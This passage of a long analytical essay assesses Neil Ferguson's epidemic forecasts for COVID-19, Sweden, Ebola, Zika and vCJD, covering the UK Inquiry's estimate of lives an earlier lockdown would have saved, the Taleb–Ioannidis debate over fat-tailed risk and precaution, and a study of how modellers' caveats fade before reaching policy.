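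Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested how much uncertain inputs could change the program's output. They narrowed its 940 input parameters to the 19 that mattered most, then ran the simulation many times with different plausible values. The program amplified the uncertainty in the inputs by up to 300%, and the simulations still matched recorded deaths poorly. They concluded that researchers also had to examine the model's structure and the assumed policies. This is probably the most damaging of the technical findings, because governments saw tables of single numbers when a fair presentation would have shown wide ranges.

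Joseph Friedman and colleagues (2021) compared COVID-19 forecasts with later deaths. Out of 386 public models, they found seven that covered the whole world and kept dated copies of their predictions. For forecasts made in October 2020, the typical error after six weeks was between 7% and 13%. Imperial's forecasts tended to overestimate mortality. They came from a simpler model than the one in Report 9, so the result is little help in judging that report's projection of 510,000 deaths, but it is direct evidence from other researchers of a tendency towards pessimism. However, several of the study's authors worked at the University of Washington institute that produced one of the competing models.

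### Sweden

Sweden kept most schools, shops and restaurants open in the spring of 2020, which made it the nearest thing to a test of a country without a lockdown. In a preprint, researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere adapted Imperial's approach to Swedish data and projected between 80,000 and 100,000 deaths by July under policies like those Sweden had adopted. Sweden recorded about 5,500. Critics often attribute the higher projection to Imperial's own model. When the preprint came up at a House of Lords hearing in June 2020, Ferguson replied that the Uppsala researchers had developed their own model and that his group had played no part in choosing its inputs.

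Ferguson can fairly say that number wasn't his, but in late March an Imperial team that included him published projections for most countries. Assuming an R0 of 3, the team projected about 90,000 deaths in Sweden if nobody did anything, and about 42,000 if the whole population kept its distance without suppressing the virus. A year later, Sweden had recorded about 13,500 deaths.

The projection of 90,000 deaths in Sweden depended on a condition that never held. The projection of 42,000 is harder to excuse because it assumed conditions close to what happened there. Swedes stayed at home more than the law required, and their caution and the mild rules together stopped the first wave from growing. The team's distancing scenario had assumed that the wave would keep growing. Imperial's suppression totals were too low for Britain, and its mitigation total was about three times too high for Sweden.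 Its biological assumptions were roughly right for both countries, and the errors came largely from guesses about what people and governments would do.

### Two forecasts that failed

Two of Ferguson's public statements during the pandemic were much closer to forecasts. In one, on 25 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, he told MPs that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be substantially lower. Deaths passed 40,000 by early June. His estimate was in line with the suppression totals in Report 9, and both failed for some of the same reasons. It is also the clearest example in his record of a far too optimistic forecast.

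Ferguson's better-known error was an overestimate. On 18 July 2021, the day before England lifted most of its remaining restrictions, he told the BBC that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable" and that the real question was whether the number would double again. Britain was then recording about 50,000 a day. Cases began to fall within days and had roughly halved by the end of the month. They did not reach 100,000 until late December, when Omicron, a variant unknown in July, was spreading.

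That July, the European football championship, which had filled pubs and living rooms, had just ended, schools were closing for the summer, and the contact-tracing app was telling hundreds of thousands of people to isolate. A forecaster could reasonably have missed the combined effect of these changes, but Ferguson's certainty is hard to defend. "Almost inevitable" implies a probability of perhaps 95% or more, and he was predicting the behaviour of a whole country in the week its rules changed. He later called the statement "ill-advised", which is a better answer than his first one, about being wrong in the right direction.

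### The Inquiry and the 23,000 lives

In November 2025 the UK COVID-19 Inquiry published its findings on how the UK's four governments had made their decisions, and summed up the response as "too little, too late". It found that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of first-wave deaths. It also thought that the country might have avoided a full lockdown if ministers had brought in milder measures sooner.

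Ferguson had said much the same to MPs in June 2020, when he told them that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the final death toll. He reasoned that infections had been doubling every three to four days, so a week's delay allowed about two doublings. The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 lives saved comes from more careful work by Knock and colleagues, including Ferguson. They fitted a model that includes care homes to data from each English region, then moved the fall in transmission at lockdown one week earlier and reran the simulation. Deaths in the first wave dropped from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of lives saved could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

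The main objection is that the model may overstate the effect of lockdown. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, inferred from the dates of deaths that infections were probably already falling before 23 March, as people cut their contacts voluntarily or on the advice of 16 March. If so, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer people than the model estimates. Knock and colleagues found that only the lockdown reduced transmission enough for infections to fall. The two analyses differ by days on when the fall began, but the time from infection to death varies by weeks, so data on deaths alone cannot show which is right. The vets and modellers had the same argument about the foot-and-mouth cull.

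The count also stops in July 2020. Report 9's reasoning implies that people who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus the next winter. Vaccines arrived in time to protect some of them, and treatment had improved by then. An earlier lockdown would therefore probably have saved many lives over the whole pandemic, but not necessarily 23,000.

Ferguson and colleagues published Report 9 on 16 March, the day the Inquiry's alternative lockdown begins, and wrote in it that they had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. To lock down that day, ministers would have had to act ahead of the modelling they were waiting for. The Inquiry's broader criticism, that the government wasted February, is easier to sustain because it depends on warnings ministers already had rather than on a simulation.

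Heneghan and Jefferson still dispute the estimate of 23,000, and they have some grounds for distrusting its source. The estimate supports criticism of the government for acting late, and it comes from the group whose advice the government was slow to take. That is a reason for people with no stake in the answer to repeat the calculation, using a method that doesn't assume in advance when transmission changed.

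## What the record is used to argue about models of catastrophe

### Figures that were never reached

The worst numbers in this record never came true. Critics of catastrophe models usually begin with this fact, but on its own it is weak evidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated modeller publishes 95% ranges for four unrelated epidemics. Each outcome has a 97.5% chance of staying below the top of its range, so the chance that all four do is 0.975⁴, or about 90%. The modeller would have to publish 28 such ranges before the chance of at least one outcome exceeding its upper limit passed 50%.

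Suppose an alarmist sets upper limits so high that outcomes exceed them only one time in a thousand. The chance that four epidemics all stay within those limits is 99.6%. That result is only about 1.1 times as likely with the alarmist as with the honest modeller, so it should barely change anyone's mind about which of them set the limits.

Ferguson can't claim that 90% for himself, though. Of the four figures for human diseases on the critics' lists, only the one for vCJD came from a 95% range. Two others were a reasonable worst case and a no-control scenario, which have no stated probability, so nobody can work out how often outcomes should exceed them. The fourth, for bird flu, was a calculation he did for a journalist. The successive vCJD ranges aren't independent, because they cover the same epidemic with much the same method.

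*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) gives the predicted range for British swine flu deaths as 3,100 to 65,000. There were 457, so even the bottom of the range was nearly seven times too high. Although these figures were planning assumptions rather than a confidence interval, the usual defence that worst cases are supposed to overshoot does not apply to the lower figure.

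A forecast of zero to 67 million British deaths would be correct in every epidemic, so forecasters use scores that penalise wide ranges as well as misses. For a 95% range, one common score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. The 2002 vCJD range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths contains the outcome so far, 94, and scores 49,950. A range of 100 to 1,000, where the group's best-fitting models lay, would have missed by six deaths and scored 900 + 240 = 1,140. The published range's score is more than 40 times as high, though the group had reasons for not offering the narrower one as its 95% range.

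### Projections the lists leave out

The critics chose their examples after they knew the outcomes, and some who borrowed the examples did not check them. The first version of Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), posted on 11 June, made the same mistake as National Review. It attributed the predicted 150,000 deaths from mad cow disease (BSE) to foot-and-mouth disease, and blamed the prediction for the slaughter of millions of animals. It cited the paper on BSE in sheep. The mistake had been corrected by 25 June.

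None of the lists includes Ferguson's first COVID-19 estimate. On 17 January 2020, when China had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020), which Ferguson co-wrote, put the true number at 1,723 by 12 January (range 427 to 4,471). The team worked backwards from three cases found in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from an airport serving 19 million, and an infected person had about ten days to travel before the illness was detected. Each case therefore had roughly a 1 in 576 chance of being detected overseas, so three cases abroad implied about 1,700 in Wuhan. Five days later, with seven cases abroad, Imai and colleagues raised the estimate to 4,000 by 18 January (range 1,000 to 9,700).

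Nobody knows the true number, but later counts suggest that these estimates were about right or too low. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* cites 3,072 confirmed cases, not necessarily all in Wuhan, with symptoms that began by 19 January. This is probably an undercount, because many patients were never tested. *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* later used a model to estimate 3,229 cases in Wuhan by 10 January, near the top of Imperial's first range, and 17,013 by 20 January, far above its second. The comparison is rough because Imperial counted only people ill enough to need hospital. Read, Bridgen and colleagues (2021), in *Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)*, estimated that the authorities were finding only about 5% of infections. Imperial was right that the outbreak was many times larger than the official count,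 and reported this early enough to be useful.

The Ebola projection was too high. In September 2014 a World Health Organization team that included Ferguson projected more than 20,000 confirmed and probable cases in West Africa by 2 November if control measures did not change. The count on that date was about 13,000, even with suspected cases included. Sierra Leone came close to its projected 5,000, but Guinea had fewer than a third of its projected 5,740. Control measures did change that autumn, so the projection's assumption did not hold, as in other scenarios, but six weeks was a short time for such a large difference to develop in Guinea.

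Ferguson and colleagues wrote in *Science* in July 2016 that the Latin American Zika epidemic could not be contained, would largely end within three years as people became immune, and would probably not return on that scale for at least another decade. Reported cases in the Americas fell by roughly nine tenths in 2017. The forecast of an end within three years was right, though the epidemic ended sooner than that, and it is too early to judge the forecast about the following decade.

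Adding these cases weakens the claim that Ferguson's errors all run one way, but his defenders and critics both chose which cases to cite. Studies that score every forecast from a group of models avoid this problem. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, scored four American models that predicted daily COVID-19 deaths in New York State. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the recorded figure. The best known of the four, from the University of Washington, predicted far too many intensive care patients in late March, and by late April it predicted there would be none by mid-May. In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers some 9.7 million forecasts and finds that ranges meant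 to contain 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half while the big waves were growing.

These results are more damaging to epidemic forecasting than anything on the critics' lists. But they show that forecasters were overconfident and erred both too high and too low, not that they consistently erred too high.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Defenders often reply that a warning can prevent what it warns of. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call it obvious that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy once people have changed their behaviour because of it. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly defends the projections that assumed no control measures, because predictions, behaviour and epidemics affect each other. This argument helps Ferguson more for some diseases than for others.

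| Figure | Could the warning have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|
| vCJD, 2000 to 2003 | Hardly. The people it counted had already eaten the beef, and there was no treatment |
| Foot-and-mouth, August 2001 | Yes. Farmers and officials could keep up hygiene and culling |
| Bird flu, 2005 | Mostly no. The virus never began spreading between people, though culling poultry may have lowered the chance |
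| Swine flu, 2009 | Very little. The virus was far milder than the worst case assumed |
| Ebola, September 2014 | Yes. Treatment beds, foreign aid and safer burials all increased that autumn |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | Yes. The government and the public both changed course |
| COVID-19, July 2021 | Barely. Cases began falling within days, so many of the infections that didn't happen would have come before he spoke |

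The argument therefore doesn't help with the three older human diseases, which the critics rely on most. Where it does apply, it risks making warnings impossible to disprove, because a modeller can claim to have been right if disaster follows and claim that the warning worked if it doesn't. Taleb and colleagues give the example of Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease scientist, who said in June 2020 that the country could reach 100,000 new cases a day. They call this a signal about what inaction would bring and say nobody should score it as a forecast. American cases passed 100,000 a day that November, so his warning was accurate, but on their reasoning a much lower peak would not have counted against it.

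Modellers can avoid this problem by checking a scenario's assumptions before they check its numbers. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, did this for a project in which four to nine teams at a time projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. All the teams in a round used the same four scenarios, which usually combined a high and a low value for each of two unknowns, such as vaccine uptake and the infectiousness of a new variant.

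The evaluators first found that the truth had fallen between the high and low values for 14 of the 19 pairs they could test. They then discarded all the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, which happened 22 weeks into a projection on average. For the remaining weeks, they compared the recorded numbers with projections from only the scenarios closest to events. The 95% ranges of the combined projection contained about 79% of outcomes, against roughly 40% for a typical single model. The combined projection also beat a model that assumed no change, but it projected a rise in only 24% of the periods when the numbers were rising, which is little sign of a tendency to exaggerate the threat.

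This method cannot score the 510,000 deaths in Report 9, because the condition they depended on never held. It could score the suppression totals if somebody reran the model with the restrictions Britain really had, and the Edinburgh rerun of 2020 did part of that. A full rerun would still leave the problem that Howerton and colleagues had no data good enough to test assumptions about distancing and other restrictions, which are the assumptions that differ between Report 9's scenarios.

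### Acting on the extreme or the expected outcome

Even a well-made range does not settle which part of it a government should prepare for. In June 2020 the organisers of a debate on this question asked John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, to set out opposing views. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), both thought that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. Ioannidis thought governments needed forecasts and had received bad ones. Taleb thought it was a mistake to base decisions on single numbers, so his argument does not defend Ferguson's tables.

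Taleb and colleagues start from the claim that pandemic deaths are *fat-tailed*, which means that the probability of a very large toll falls slowly as the toll grows. For large x, the chance of at least x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−α). From 72 historical epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb had estimated that α is below 1. If α were 0.5, a pandemic ten times as deadly would be about a third as likely, so each tenfold step up in size would add about three times as much to the expected toll as the step before. The average would then depend almost entirely on disasters that are missing from most records, and past averages would be a useless guide. (The world's population sets a ceiling on deaths, so the true average is finite, but it is still very hard to estimate.)

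Their second argument concerns exponential growth. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and grows for 60 days at a rate that is probably 10% a day but could be 5% or 15%. With continuous growth, the central rate gives about 40,000 cases, the low rate 2,000 and the high rate 810,000. Although the low and high rates are equally far from the central rate, the average of their results is ten times the central result. An upper limit that reflects this uncertainty will therefore often be many times the likely outcome, at least before immunity or changes in behaviour slow the growth.

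Taleb and colleagues conclude that when a risk is contagious and could be ruinous, governments should act early and plan for extreme outcomes. They describe lockdowns as a consequence of failing to take cheaper steps, such as quarantining travellers, preventing superspreading events and wearing masks, so their argument isn't quite a case for lockdowns.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that precautions can kill people too. New York's governor said in the spring of 2020 that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 people were in hospital with the virus on 10 April, when the number of patients in intensive care fell for the first time. By then hospitals had postponed cancer treatment, and people with heart attacks were staying at home. To free beds, New York had also ordered nursing homes to accept COVID-19 patients. Chin and colleagues report that hospitals sent them more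 than 4,500 such patients and that more than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes, though how many of those people caught the virus from the transferred patients is disputed. Taleb compares precaution to fire insurance, and Ioannidis and colleagues answer that a long lockdown may be like paying more for the insurance than the house is worth.

A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. If it costs a fiftieth of the loss, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%, and a government that acts at about that level will see around 49 false alarms for every real one. If it costs half the loss, the government should act only when disaster is more likely than not. Good policy therefore produces many false alarms when precautions are cheap relative to the loss, but a long run of them is a sign of bad policy when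 precautions are expensive. The ratio is very different for stockpiling a vaccine and for closing a country's schools. The calculation also needs a probability, which is why Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether governments should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and what other harms they should accept in doing so.

Taleb and colleagues reject this kind of cost-benefit calculation for risks of ruin, as nobody would make one before playing Russian roulette. Their argument is good for an unknown pathogen that might threaten civilisation, but weaker for a disease projected to kill under 1% of the population without controls, which would be a catastrophe, but one that society would survive.

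The two sides are closer on early action than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible. The dispute is over what should happen as evidence arrives. In the journal version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues argue that extreme-value methods become less useful once there is plenty of data about a particular disease. Taleb and colleagues say that the tail keeps its shape whatever researchers learn. For a known disease, Ioannidis seems to be right. Once antibody surveys have measured the infection fatality ratio well, the possible death toll has a ceiling unless the virus changes. The government should have cut the swine flu worst case faster for that reason. But better data can also confirm a grim estimate, as it did for COVID-19, where the fatality ratio was close to the one in Report 9.

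They also disagree about how the 72 epidemics were selected. Ioannidis and colleagues say that historians remember the worst outbreaks and have missed thousands of others that killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues reply that a study of extremes should select extremes, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 also give an α below 1. But resampling the recorded epidemics cannot account for the unrecorded ones. If many of the missing outbreaks killed a few thousand people each, the real tail is thinner than estimated.

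In April 2020, Ioannidis let CNN and the Washington Post quote him as expecting fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, but there had been about 116,000 by 23 June. In what he called "a fool's confession", he attributed the error mainly to behaving like an expert when journalists wanted certainty. To support his case, he also relied on a pessimistic projection that long lockdowns might cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025. The World Health Organization later estimated that all the disruption from the pandemic had caused almost half a million from 2020 to 2022. The costs of precaution were therefore real, but the people warning about them also relied on scenarios.

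### From caveat to certainty

Ioannidis and colleagues complain that leaders treat predictions as crystal balls. Christley, Mort and colleagues studied how this can happen (*Wrong, but Useful*, 2013). They interviewed 24 scientists, officials and advisers and compared what people said in private with what appeared in papers, reports and evidence to Parliament, mostly about the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic.

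In interviews, modellers spoke freely about bad data. One said that the official coordinates for some farms put them in the middle of the North Sea. A scientific paper would describe the same kind of data as unique and detailed in its main text and leave the problems to an online supplement. By the time the results reached Parliament, the caveats could disappear. David King told MPs that modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different policies, while a journal article about the same model said only that the model could help to explore the policies' expected effects.

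One of the examples appears to involve Ferguson, whom the reference list points to as the shared author of two documents. A paper on the 2001 epidemic said that its model could in many cases "predict exactly which farms would become infected". A report to the government the following year said that results for single farms were so uncertain as to be "of limited utility". The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the paper was about reproducing a past epidemic and the report was about using models to make policy. But an official who read only the paper would have been far too confident in the model's predictions.

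Some modellers feared they would lose influence if they were candid. "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start," one said. Officials mostly felt unable to judge a model and relied on the modellers to tell them how far to trust it. Christley and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *certainty trough*, in which the people who build a technology know its weaknesses and those who only use it tend to trust it more.

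The study cannot show how common any of this is, because its authors picked the extracts to illustrate their argument. It also offers some evidence against the charge that models drive policy. One official said that when ministers have already decided, a supportive model lets them tick a box, and nobody asks much about its uncertainty. A modeller who had watched the 2001 epidemic thought the government had generally used the models to reinforce decisions it had already made.
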